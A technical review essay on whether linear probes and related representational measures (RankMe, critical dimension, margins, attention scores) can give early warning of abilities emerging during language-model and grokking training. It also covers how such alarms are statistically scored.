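Billa's probe predicts the next token from the final layer, as the model's own output head does. The output head multiplies the final activation *h* by a matrix *U* to give every possible token a score. The probe computes *Wh* + *b*, which is the same kind of function with different weights, so it is in effect a second output head, refitted at each checkpoint.

This makes the gap less surprising. The probe could in principle copy the model's head exactly, so with enough training data it should do at least as well on the task. The probe is also less constrained. Billa fitted a separate probe for each task, while the model has one head for all eight, and that head must share its weights with the table that turns input characters into vectors.

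A small fault in the output head can produce a large gap between probe accuracy and model accuracy. Suppose a model always gives the correct digit its second-highest score, just below the score for a space, so it gets every answer wrong. A probe that differs from the output head by a single number, which lowers the score for spaces, gets every answer right. The probe correctly shows that the earlier layers have already computed the digit, but the model needs only a small correction before it can answer, and training might make that correction within a few steps.

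Billa also fitted probes to each layer of the smallest model. For addition, multiplication and sorting, probe accuracy improved 3 to 11 times as much at the deepest layer as at the shallowest. Billa suggests that layers near the output learn first because they receive the strongest training signal. However, this model has only two layers, so the result compares only one layer with the other. A gap at a middle layer of a deeper network would be more useful for early warning, because the later layers would still have to learn to use the information.

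### Collapse and recovery

Billa also looked for a signal that needs no labels. RankMe estimates how many directions the activations for a task spread over. To compute it, Billa put the final-layer activations for the task's 200 examples into a matrix and found its singular values, which measure the spread along each direction. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and

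RankMe = exp(−Σ *s*ᵢ log *s*ᵢ)

If *k* directions have equal shares, RankMe is *k*. If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4. The calculation took about a second per checkpoint on the smallest model, much less time than the probes took.

RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model size, then recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2.0 at every size. Billa connects this value with earlier work showing that networks can do modular arithmetic by placing numbers on a circle, which takes two dimensions. For multiplication the minimum was higher in larger models.

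Billa counts RankMe as a precursor if its low point comes before the model reaches 50% accuracy. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication at the middle level, this held in all 54 combinations of task, model size and random seed. But the test is very easy to pass, because the low point comes early in training for every task and these three tasks take thousands of steps to learn. Almost anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps would also pass the test in all 54 cases.

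The result also depends on which event is used to date learning. Across all three difficulty levels, the low point came first in 89% of cases for the 25- and 85-million-parameter models. When Billa instead dated learning by the midpoint of the rise in log-probability, the rate for the 85-million-parameter model dropped to 22%.

Billa's claim that RankMe shows whether an ability is coming, though not when, seems too strong. Billa didn't test how often RankMe falls and recovers without the ability following. The calculation for the smallest model left out the hardest multiplication task because the model never learned it. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the fall also didn't predict which ability would come first.

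Billa screened seven additional benchmarks for an ability that appears late in the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and found one, logical deduction, which requires working out an order in several steps. The model scored 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps, from RankMe's recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy. Under the 50% threshold used for the small models, only the final checkpoint would qualify, and the gap would be nearly three times as long.

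The 410-million-parameter Pythia model had the same early fall, reaching a low of 6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger model. Its accuracy on logical deduction peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. An alarm based on the fall and recovery would have gone off for both models. Billa didn't fit probes to either model, so the Pythia results describe only the shape of the activations and don't show whether the answer was decodable early.

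### Representation and readout in grokking

Grokking offers a cleaner test of whether representations improve before behaviour does. In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly while its accuracy on new examples stays near chance, and much later that accuracy rises abruptly. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split each network into an encoder, which turns the input into a final activation, and a readout, the last linear layer. They tracked the two parts separately on three tasks:

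- adding two numbers modulo 113;
- composing two permutations of five objects;
- finding the parity of three hidden bits among forty.

In each case the network chooses one label per input, so a probe and the network can be scored in the same way. This avoids the mismatch between tokens and whole answers in Billa's table.

Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. When the activations for two labels are projected onto a random space with fewer dimensions, a linear boundary can usually still separate the labels if the space is large enough. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which this works half the time. A low value means that many different readouts could tell the labels apart, so the network doesn't depend on finding one particular direction.

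The critical dimension fell throughout training. For activations from training examples, about 20% to 80% of the fall came before accuracy on test examples began to rise sharply, depending on the task and architecture. For activations from test examples, the share was about 5% to 50%. This counts against a strict version of an earlier theory, in which a network's internal features barely change until grokking begins.

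Meanwhile, the readout was fitting the training examples. Chou and colleagues measured how well the activations matched the labels, using a metric that reflects how fast a new linear readout would begin to learn from those activations. Before grokking, the match was much better for training examples than for test examples. This gap shrank as test accuracy rose, and it was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. They suggest that the encoder improves slowly while the readout learns faster and comes to rely on features that work only for the training set.

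This is probably the best evidence in this area that something useful changes inside a network while its behaviour on new examples is flat. But the figure varies, and at 5% nearly all the improvement on test examples comes after the onset, so a monitor would have almost nothing to detect. The critical dimension can also change when probe accuracy doesn't. Chou and colleagues show this with two simulated clouds of points. Stretching both clouds parallel to the boundary between them raises the critical dimension but leaves the accuracy of the best linear classifier unchanged. An early fall in critical dimension therefore doesn't guarantee an early rise in probe accuracy.

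Chou and colleagues also repeated an earlier study that had produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 training images. Probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, so a developer watching the probe would have expected the model to get worse. With ordinary initial weights and more images, both the delayed improvement and this pattern disappeared. They conclude that the unusual training set-up had damaged the representation and that the late improvement was not genuine grokking.

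It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The grokking networks are trained on the same few thousand examples for hundreds or thousands of passes, so the readout can easily memorise them. Billa generated new examples throughout training, and Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa for fewer than three passes through its data. Memorising helps much less in those conditions, so the readout may not fall as far behind the encoder.

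### Jumps between model sizes

The master's thesis *Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for internal changes that accompany jumps in behaviour between models of different sizes. It screened 65 tasks in each of eight families of open-weight language models for abrupt gains. It then selected 27 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and fitted a linear probe to every layer of 37 models. This gave 216 sequences to compare, one for each subject in each family, which the thesis sorted into strong jumps, weak jumps and smooth improvement.

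In families with a strong jump, probes began to succeed at a relatively earlier layer as models got larger, while the layer with the highest accuracy moved deeper, so decodable information spread over more of the network. Sequences with smooth improvement sometimes had a localised signal but never developed this broad pattern in the late layers. Total decodable information, measured as probe accuracy above chance across the layers, followed behaviour more consistently for strong and weak jumps than for smooth improvement.

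These results suggest that a jump in test scores can reflect a real internal change and is not always produced by the metric. They are much less helpful for early warning. The 37 models span eight families, so each sequence from smaller to larger models has fewer than five on average. The internal changes lined up best with behavioural jumps between the same two neighbouring sizes. Comparing models of different sizes can't show whether either change came first during the training of any single model. The subjects in the thesis were also chosen after the behavioural screening, so the same relationship may not hold for an arbitrary task.

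### Behaviour can come first

For some concepts the order may even be reversed. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied when a model can first be steered by adding a vector to its activations. They used checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved every 15,000 steps. To find a direction for anger, they gave the model pairs of short scenarios, one about anger and one about another emotion, computed the difference between the two scenarios' last-token activations, and took the direction along which these differences varied most. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations in ten of the upper layers and asked ChatGPT to rate how angry the resulting text was.

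Steering had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it began to work quite suddenly, although the model could already express anger in response to a prompt. The direction also formed late. The scores that measure how well it lines up with the model's activations looked like noise at every layer before 48% of training, and were above 0.8 in the upper layers after 68%. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly.

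She and her colleagues ran a similar test on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with steering directions taken from the difference between right and wrong answers. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones. On the two ARC sets of science questions, it helped only at the last checkpoint.

A developer who waited for a clear anger direction would therefore have noticed it only after the model could already write angry text. This suggests that the linear form may not always come first, but it doesn't show that a probe would have failed. The method used by She and colleagues finds the direction of greatest variation, which may have more to do with the wording of the scenarios than with anger. A probe trained on labels could ignore that variation and might have succeeded earlier. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint briefly on dialogue before testing it, so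 their results may partly reflect how well each checkpoint responded to fine-tuning.

The date of 68% is also somewhat uncertain. It depends on ChatGPT's ratings and on the strength of the steering, which She and colleagues chose by trial and error. If activations grow over training, adding the same vector changes an early checkpoint more than a late one. Steering could then appear to start working simply because the activations had grown large enough for a vector of that size.

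### When there is room for a gap

Billa argues that whether there is a gap between the internal change and the change in behaviour depends on how hard the task is for a particular model. In this account, models learn an easy task during the first large change in their activations, so there is no gap, while a hard task takes thousands more steps. The seven standard benchmarks Billa tried on Pythia fit this account, since they were easy for the models with at least 410 million parameters and showed no gap.

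The argument is partly circular, because Billa sorts tasks into easy and hard by how long the models took to learn them. The probe results also fit it poorly, because the clearest differences between probe and model came from copying, reversing and sorting, which all count as easy. This can happen because a probe can be briefly ahead of the model even when RankMe has no separate low point. Detecting such a short lead requires frequent checkpoints. Liu and colleagues saved most of theirs 20,000 steps apart, so they would have missed a lead of a few hundred steps.

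Tasks also tend to get easier as models get larger. Billa's smallest model took 6,900 steps to learn multiplication at the middle difficulty level, and the largest took 3,400. Although the largest model was slower than the smallest on the hardest addition task, in general a lead time measured on a small model may overestimate the lead time for a larger one.

Tasks near the limit of what a model can learn therefore leave the most room for a warning, but the model may never learn them, as with two-digit multiplication in Billa's smallest model and logical deduction in Pythia-410M. A signal that appears early on such tasks needs testing on runs like these, where any alarm would have been false.

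## Accuracy, slope and margin as signals over training

A developer who fits a probe at every checkpoint would most obviously use its accuracy as the warning signal, but could also track how fast accuracy rises (the slope) or how far examples lie from the probe's boundary (the margin). Which signal works best depends on the stage of training and the number of test items.

### Level, slope and margin

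The level is a probe's held-out accuracy at one checkpoint. If it is well above the scores for an untrained network, a bag-of-words baseline and a control task, training has probably made the information easier for a linear probe to read. One checkpoint is not enough to tell whether accuracy is still changing.

The slope is the rate at which accuracy changes over a window of recent checkpoints. The usual estimate comes from a straight line fitted by least squares. For five evenly spaced checkpoints with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅, it is

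slope = (2*a*₅ + *a*₄ − *a*₂ − 2*a*₁) / 10

per interval between checkpoints. A positive slope could announce that learning is under way while the level is still too low to trigger an alarm. Extending the line also gives a rough date for crossing a threshold.

The margin of an example is its signed distance from the probe's boundary:

*m* = *y*(*w* · *h* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖

Here *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. The margin is positive when the probe is right, so accuracy is the share of examples with a positive margin and doesn't depend on how large the margins are. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A mean margin of 2 gives 97.7% accuracy and a mean of 3 gives 99.9%, and on 40 test items both would usually give 39 or 40 correct answers. The mean margin has a standard error of 1/√40, or 0.16, so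 the rise from 2 to 3 is easy to see. After accuracy has stopped rising, a growing margin could show that the two classes are still moving apart. A shrinking margin could be an early sign that accuracy will fall.

Dividing by ‖*w*‖ is necessary because doubling *w* and *b* doubles every score without changing any prediction. When a linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights can always reduce its loss by making the weights larger, so the raw scores depend on when fitting stopped.

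### How much noise a slope contains

The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 40 items and an accuracy of 0.8, this is 0.063. If the errors at the five checkpoints are independent, the variance of the slope is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/100 = 1/10 of the variance of a single accuracy. The slope's standard error is therefore 0.063/√10, or 0.02 per interval. A developer can't distinguish a slope below about 0.04 per interval from zero at the usual 95% confidence level.

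| Test items | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of slope, per interval | Smallest detectable slope | Rise across the five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 16 points |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 2 points |

In Billa's arithmetic tasks, a typical probe score just before the models learned a task was 0.80. With 40 test items, a probe at that score would have had to start the window at about 0.64 for its slope to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

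A longer window also reduces the noise in the slope. For *k* evenly spaced checkpoints, the slope's variance is the variance of one accuracy divided by *k*(*k*² − 1)/12. With 40 items, going from five checkpoints to ten therefore cuts the slope's standard error from 0.02 to 0.007. But a longer window takes longer to show a recent rise, because it averages the rise with the flat stretch before it.

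These figures use the normal approximation, which is unreliable for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when accuracy is near 100%. If a probe gets 40 out of 40 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for a single accuracy, runs from 0.91 to 1.

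### Reusing the same test items

The calculation above assumes that errors at different checkpoints are independent, but the developer scores every checkpoint on the same items. If those 40 items happen to be easy, measured accuracy will be too high at every checkpoint, though the slope may be unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve does not show this kind of error at all. A smooth probe curve is therefore not evidence that the measured level of accuracy is correct.

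Comparisons between checkpoints should use the changes on individual items. Suppose a probe gets 32 of 40 items right at one checkpoint and 36 at a later one. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of 0.079 for the difference of 0.10. If the later probe corrected four mistakes and made no new ones, the paired standard error is 0.047. The gain then looks barely significant, but only four items changed. If each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

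The effect of shared items on the slope depends on how quickly the correlation between errors at different checkpoints fades with time. If the errors at every pair of checkpoints have a correlation of 0.75, the slope's standard error halves from 0.02 to 0.01. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints and halves with each further interval, the standard error rises slightly, to 0.022. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that gives each group of related scores a common offset, which implies equal correlation within the group. This seems a poor assumption for checkpoints, since a network at step 10,000 usually resembles itself at step 10,100 more than at step 50,000.

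With a paired bootstrap, the developer doesn't have to guess the correlation between checkpoints. They keep a table with one row per test item and one column per checkpoint, recording whether the probe was right. They draw 40 rows at random with replacement, using the same rows for every checkpoint to preserve the correlation, and recompute all five accuracies and the slope. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes gives an interval.

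Wang shows how much pairing can matter by comparing two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software problems. The difference between the runs looked meaningless when the bootstrap ignored the pairing. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Probes may gain less from averaging, because a fitted probe always gives the same answer for the same activation, whereas Wang's models could answer the same problem differently each time. Averaging can still smooth out fluctuations between checkpoints, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) found useful for comparing models during training. But an average over the last five checkpoints is centred two intervals in the past, which is a real drawback for a warning system.

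The bootstrap also has to resample whole prompts, pairs or templates, because related test items, such as the three digits of one sum or two sentences that differ in a single word, are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error on popular language-model tests. Resampling test items does not capture the variation that comes from the probe's training set, so the developer should also refit the probes on several different splits.

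### Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

The slope also depends on how the developer measures time. Billa's checkpoints were 100 steps apart at first, 500 apart after step 10,000 and 2,000 apart after step 50,000. If probe accuracy rose at a constant rate per training step, its slope per checkpoint would increase fivefold at step 10,000 and fourfold at step 50,000. An alarm based on slope per checkpoint could go off at either point even though accuracy was rising no faster per step.

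A logarithmic time axis can also make a steady rise look like a sudden take-off. Suppose accuracy rises by one percentage point every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 32,000. Each doubling of the step number takes up the same width on the axis, so the curve rises by 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 points over equal distances. In general, the slope on a natural-log axis is the slope per step multiplied by the step number.

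Log-spaced checkpoints can make sense when most of the change happens early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied three models of about a billion parameters and could identify most of the circuit it was looking for after 0.3% to 2% of training. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have missed its formation. However, the paper used only ten log-spaced checkpoints per model, and it acknowledges that a finer grid would separate transitions that this one lumps together. A line fitted to such checkpoints against training steps, rather than their logarithm, depends heavily on the last checkpoint. With checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, the last contributes about 65% of the slope's error variance.

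A rank-based measure avoids these problems. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during pretraining, uses Kendall's τ to check whether scores rise over time. Without ties, τ is the number of checkpoint pairs in which the later one scores higher, minus the number in which it scores lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Stretching the time axis doesn't change τ. However, τ doesn't measure how much scores rise. It can also be high by chance when there are few checkpoints. If all orders are equally likely, the scores of five checkpoints will rise at every step one time in 120.

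### Saturation

Probe accuracy saturates when it is so close to its ceiling that it can't register further change. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* gives an example from OLMo-2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The paper fitted probes at 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. The sentences came in pairs that differed by one word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". Accuracy averaged over the model's 16 layers rose from 59% before training to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, but was still only 95% at step 36,000.

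A slope would have helped little here, because a window of five checkpoints starting at step 0 is complete only at step 4,000, when the rise was already over.

The label was also easy to predict, since word counts alone give 86% accuracy on these pairs. The early rise therefore mostly shows how quickly moral vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary. To address this, the paper introduces a harder, compositional set of 200 pairs, in which the moral difference depends on how words combine. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Word counts give only 63% accuracy on this set.

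The paper dates each probe's onset to the first checkpoint at which accuracy averaged over all layers reaches 70%:

| Probe | Word-count accuracy | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, single word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral, compositional | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The onsets follow the same order as the word-count scores, so the paper is right not to treat the order as evidence that the model learns moral words before moral composition. The onset of 5,000 is also uncertain, because it comes from the average of four train-test splits whose onsets were 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. A curve that levels off at 77% crosses a 70% threshold slowly, so small errors in accuracy produce large errors in the onset.

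A transfer test provides better evidence. The compositional pairs fall into four types, such as those that vary the motive and those that vary the person affected. Probes were trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which has almost none of the same contrasting words as the other three. Their accuracy was 55% before training, passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000, while a classifier using word counts reached only about 60%. The model seems to encode something beyond individual words, and accuracy on this test passes 70% about 2,000 steps earlier than in the table. None of these step counts gives a lead time, because the study doesn't compare them with changes in what the model writes.

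### Fragility and activation scale

To follow a representation beyond saturation, the paper measures its fragility. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate of the held-out activations, at levels from 0.1 to 100 in roughly threefold steps. The critical noise is the lowest tested level at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.6. A low critical noise means a fragile representation.

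For a linear probe, the critical noise summarises the margins. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate changes an activation's distance from the boundary by a random amount with the same standard deviation. An example with margin *m* therefore stays on the correct side with probability Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example has the same margin, accuracy falls to 0.6 when *m*/σ is about 0.25, so the critical noise is about four times the margin. The paper says fragility also reflects redundancy, where several directions carry the same information. Redundancy also affects the margin, because if *k* coordinates each separate the classes by the same amount, the distance from the boundary is √*k* times what a single coordinate would give.

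Mean critical noise, the measure of fragility, fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy barely changed. It was also much higher in late layers than in early ones. These differences may not reflect how well the classes are separated, because critical noise also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies every margin and the critical noise by ten, even though the classes are separated just as well. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so the same noise is a much larger disturbance in an early layer.

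The paper corrected for this by rescaling each layer's activations to the same root-mean-square size at every checkpoint and refitting the probes. The ratio between late and early layers at step 36,000 fell from about 7 to about 2. The decline over training also disappeared, and mean critical noise instead rose from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. With this correction, critical noise seems to add little to what the flat accuracy curve already showed for this label.

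Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, uncorrected critical noise fell in early, middle and late layers alike, and rescaling the activations at each checkpoint removed the decline in the average. These results count against the paper's own advice, which is still to use uncorrected values for comparisons within a single layer, including comparisons between checkpoints. That advice assumes that the scale is fixed within a layer. A developer who tracks margins over training should rescale the activations at every checkpoint.

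In one experiment, fragility differed between fine-tuning datasets while probe accuracy barely changed. The paper fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on moral stories, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on ordinary non-moral text. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% for all three. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the two kinds of natural text. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference between the stories and the repeated statements was 0.01 to 0.91.

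### Calibrated concept profiles

Saturation can happen even faster. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on code, through two trillion tokens of training. Probes had to distinguish a Python construct from the same word used in another way, such as "for" at the start of a loop from "for" in a comment. In the untrained model, median accuracy was 0.65 on the activations passed between layers and 0.80 on the units inside a layer. At the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps, it was 0.998.

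AUROC was no better, with a median of 1.000 at every trained checkpoint Wilam tested. A harder label didn't help either, since probes that had to distinguish two grammatical roles of the same word reached a median of 0.999 at the first trained checkpoint.

The median margin kept changing, from 3.2 in the untrained model to 13.8 at step 1,000, 16.5 at step 20,000 and 14.8 at the end of pretraining. The final fall occurred for 149 of 164 constructs, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. It may still be an effect of scale, because Wilam reports the margin in the probe's own units and notes that it starts to fall when the neurons' raw responses to the constructs begin to shrink.

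Wilam's alternative to probing is the calibrated concept profile, which contains one number per neuron. For the "for" loop, Wilam takes the neuron's average activation on prompts with a loop, subtracts its average on prompts that use "for" in other ways, and divides the difference by how much the neuron normally varies on ordinary code. Wilam generates the prompts twice and uses the disagreement between the two profiles as a unit of noise.

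Profiles don't saturate, as the median construct's profile moved by 8.6 noise units over 1,000 training steps early in training and still moved by 3.6 over 1,000 steps later. These figures are probably less precise than they look, because the two sets of prompts share the same basic code examples and Wilam found the noise unit too small for confidence intervals. The larger problem for early warning is that a profile changes whenever different neurons take over the same work, which can happen without any new learning. The profile's overall size is also hard to interpret. It shrank over training for 148 of 169 constructs in raw units but grew for 144 in standardised units, because the neurons' normal variation was shrinking too.

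A removal test gives stronger evidence that the model changes in important ways after probe accuracy saturates. Wilam switched off the 5% of neurons with the largest profile entries and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token where grammar determines it. Across 16 constructs, the median extra loss compared with switching off random neurons was 0.06 nats at step 1,000, 0.25 at step 20,000 and 0.40 at the end. At step 1,000, when probe accuracy was already at its ceiling, the model's dependence on these neurons was about a seventh of its final value.

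### Choosing a reading for each phase

Before accuracy starts to rise, its level is probably the best signal to use. The margin has little advantage near chance. If margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the test set has 40 items, the mean margin has a standard error of 0.16, compared with about 0.20 when the same quantity is estimated from accuracy. A larger test set would help much more than switching from accuracy to margin.

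While accuracy is rising, its slope can add information if the window fits the speed of learning. Suppose accuracy climbs by 30 points over 5,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Accuracy then rises by 0.006 per interval, which a slope fitted to five checkpoints with 40 items each would almost never detect. Over 25 checkpoints, the slope has a standard error of about 0.0018 if errors are independent, which is enough to detect the rise about halfway through. If an ability appears within one or two checkpoints, the slope is useful only if checkpoints are more frequent. The slope is near zero both before learning starts and after accuracy saturates, so the developer also needs the accuracy level to distinguish the two.

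Once accuracy is near its ceiling, the rescaled margin is the better measure of whether the classes are still separating. But for early warning, a growing margin on an easy label may have little to do with a harder ability the model still lacks. If the ability that matters is three-digit multiplication, a saturated probe for one-digit multiplication is a good reason to start probing for the harder task.

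## Turning a probe curve into an alarm that can be scored

A rising probe curve suggests only that an ability may be on its way. To turn it into a forecast, a developer has to decide beforehand which value triggers an alarm and what the alarm predicts, then count how often the prediction comes true. Howe worked out detailed rules for this and applied them to 466 grokking runs and 118 small language models. The same scoring works for any quantity that a developer measures at each checkpoint, although Howe's main signals were probably not linear probes.

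### Leads, misses and false alarms

Under Howe's rules, the forecaster sees only the run so far and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the emergence step minus the alarm step. An alarm after emergence scores zero, and a run in which the ability emerges without an alarm is a miss. Runs in which the ability never emerges are negative runs, and the false-alarm rate is the share of these in which the forecaster raises an alarm.

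The developer chooses the alarm threshold on one set of runs, freezes it and tests it on another. Howe caps the false-alarm rate at 5% when choosing the threshold and requires at least five negative runs on each side of the split. With only five negative runs, the cap allows no false alarms, yet a signal with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would still pass one time in twenty.

Some negative runs would have acquired the ability with more training, so an alarm in one of them may be early rather than wrong. In others, the network has settled on a different internal structure. The cleanest negatives are blocked runs, in which the researcher changes the training data or the architecture to remove something the ability needs.

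An indicator can look convincing if no one counts its false alarms. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained 95 networks to add numbers modulo 97, and 51 grokked within 50,000 passes through the data. In all 51, at least one of two internal measures crossed a low threshold before test accuracy reached 95%. One of these measures is the share of the number embeddings' Fourier power in their eight strongest frequencies, with a threshold of 0.45. An alarm at that threshold would also have gone off for a stalled network described in the paper, which ended training with a share of 0.54 and a test accuracy of 28%.

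### Correlation without warning

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is a common summary of how well a signal predicts timing. It ranks the runs by alarm time and by event time, then measures how well the rankings agree. For *n* runs without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a run's two ranks. Suppose an ability emerges at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000 in three runs, and the alarm goes off 50 steps later each time. The rankings agree perfectly, so ρ is 1, although every alarm came too late. Adding any constant to the alarm times leaves ρ unchanged, so a high ρ can't distinguish a warning from a signal that merely reacts to the event.

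Howe ran into this problem with training loss. In 30 small language models, an alarm based on the loss, with a threshold found by searching in hindsight, had a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.977, the same as the best internal signal. The loss alarm's median lead was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the internal signal, and in the worst case the loss alarm went off 25 steps after the event. Howe had committed to comparing the signals by rank correlation and later conceded that this was a mistake.

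Lead time alone is also a poor way to score an alarm. An alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time, and we can only tell that it is useless by testing it on negative runs, where the capability never emerges.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that AUROC also ignores timing. Their linear probes warn that a language model is about to fall into a loop of repeated text, so time is measured in tokens within one response instead of training steps. The researchers set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm, then compared the alarms with the start of the loop. For one model, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop at the best layer as at the worst. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before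 the loop for two of the three models, but after the loop had begun for the third.

### The grokking runs

Howe's 466 grokking runs come from networks trained on modular arithmetic and on MNIST digits. An obvious signal for these runs is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks left to train freely grok at a fairly consistent norm, and that holding the norm at a chosen value changes how long grokking takes. In an ordinary run, the norm can therefore indicate how close a network is to grokking.

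On ordinary runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, and raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then took forecasters tuned on ordinary runs and tested them on networks trained with altered recipes. Some alterations held the weight norm down, and others added a loss term that pulled together the activations of chosen groups of examples. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero. The combined forecaster also failed, because it had used features related to the norm to suppress false alarms, and the new recipes changed how those features related to grokking.

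Howe's "content probe" kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps on the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms when negative runs resembled successful ones.

Howe doesn't define the content probe, and neither do two companion papers on modular arithmetic. In Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, "content" refers to which examples the extra loss term groups together. The other companion paper lists three kinds of internal measurement that Howe calls probes:

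- the Fourier measure described above;
- linear CKA, which measures how similar the current activations are to those at the end of training;
- class clustering, which measures how much more alike the activations are for examples with the same answer than for examples with different answers.

Class clustering is the most likely candidate. The 16,400-step lead comes from the MNIST networks, which have no number embeddings for the Fourier measure. Linear CKA needs activations from the end of training, which a forecaster doesn't have. The cosine gap, one version of class clustering, is the average cosine similarity between activations with the same label minus the average for activations with different labels. Howe computes it without fitting a classifier.

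The content probe is therefore probably not a linear probe, and its results may not carry over to one. If two classes differ slightly but consistently along one direction and vary widely along many others, a linear probe can separate them even though the cosine gap is close to zero. So a linear probe might give an earlier alarm than class clustering, but it might also give more false alarms.

False alarms were worst on modular arithmetic, where no forecaster kept them to 5%. Some negative runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking. Howe's second companion paper shows how this can happen, in an experiment where the extra loss term grouped pairs of numbers by size band (0–9, 10–19 and so on) instead of by their sum. Only one of 15 networks grokked, but several of the others reached substantial test accuracy by the end. An alarm based on partial progress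 can easily go off falsely on such runs.

To fix this, Howe accepted the content probe's alarm only while the weight norm was in a range that permits grokking. Howe took this range from the companion papers rather than fitting it to the test runs. With this restriction, the median lead on the altered runs was 12,400 steps, with no misses. Thresholds fitted on either type of task failed on the other, so a developer probably can't reuse a threshold from a different task.

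### Forecasting when copying begins

The language experiment forecasts when a model learns to copy a repeated sequence. This copying usually depends on two attention heads. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so the activation at each position also records the preceding token. If the text contained "A B" and the model is now at another "A", an induction head in a later layer uses this record to find the position after the first "A" and copies the "B".

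The induction head relies on the previous-token head, so Howe uses the previous-token head as the precursor. The signal is a score for how strongly a first-layer head attends to the previous token, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches 0.10. The score comes directly from the attention pattern, so it isn't a linear probe.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings and different random seeds. Emergence meant a copying advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row, which the models reached between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before emergence in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to emergence. The alarm's timing correlated with the timing of emergence at ρ = 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not predict when the jump came (ρ = −0.03).

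Public checkpoints show the same order but can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs. In Pythia, the precursor score was already 0.37 at the last checkpoint Howe tested before copying appeared. Copying appeared at the same token count in all five Pythia models Howe tested, so even a method that always predicted that count would have been right each time.

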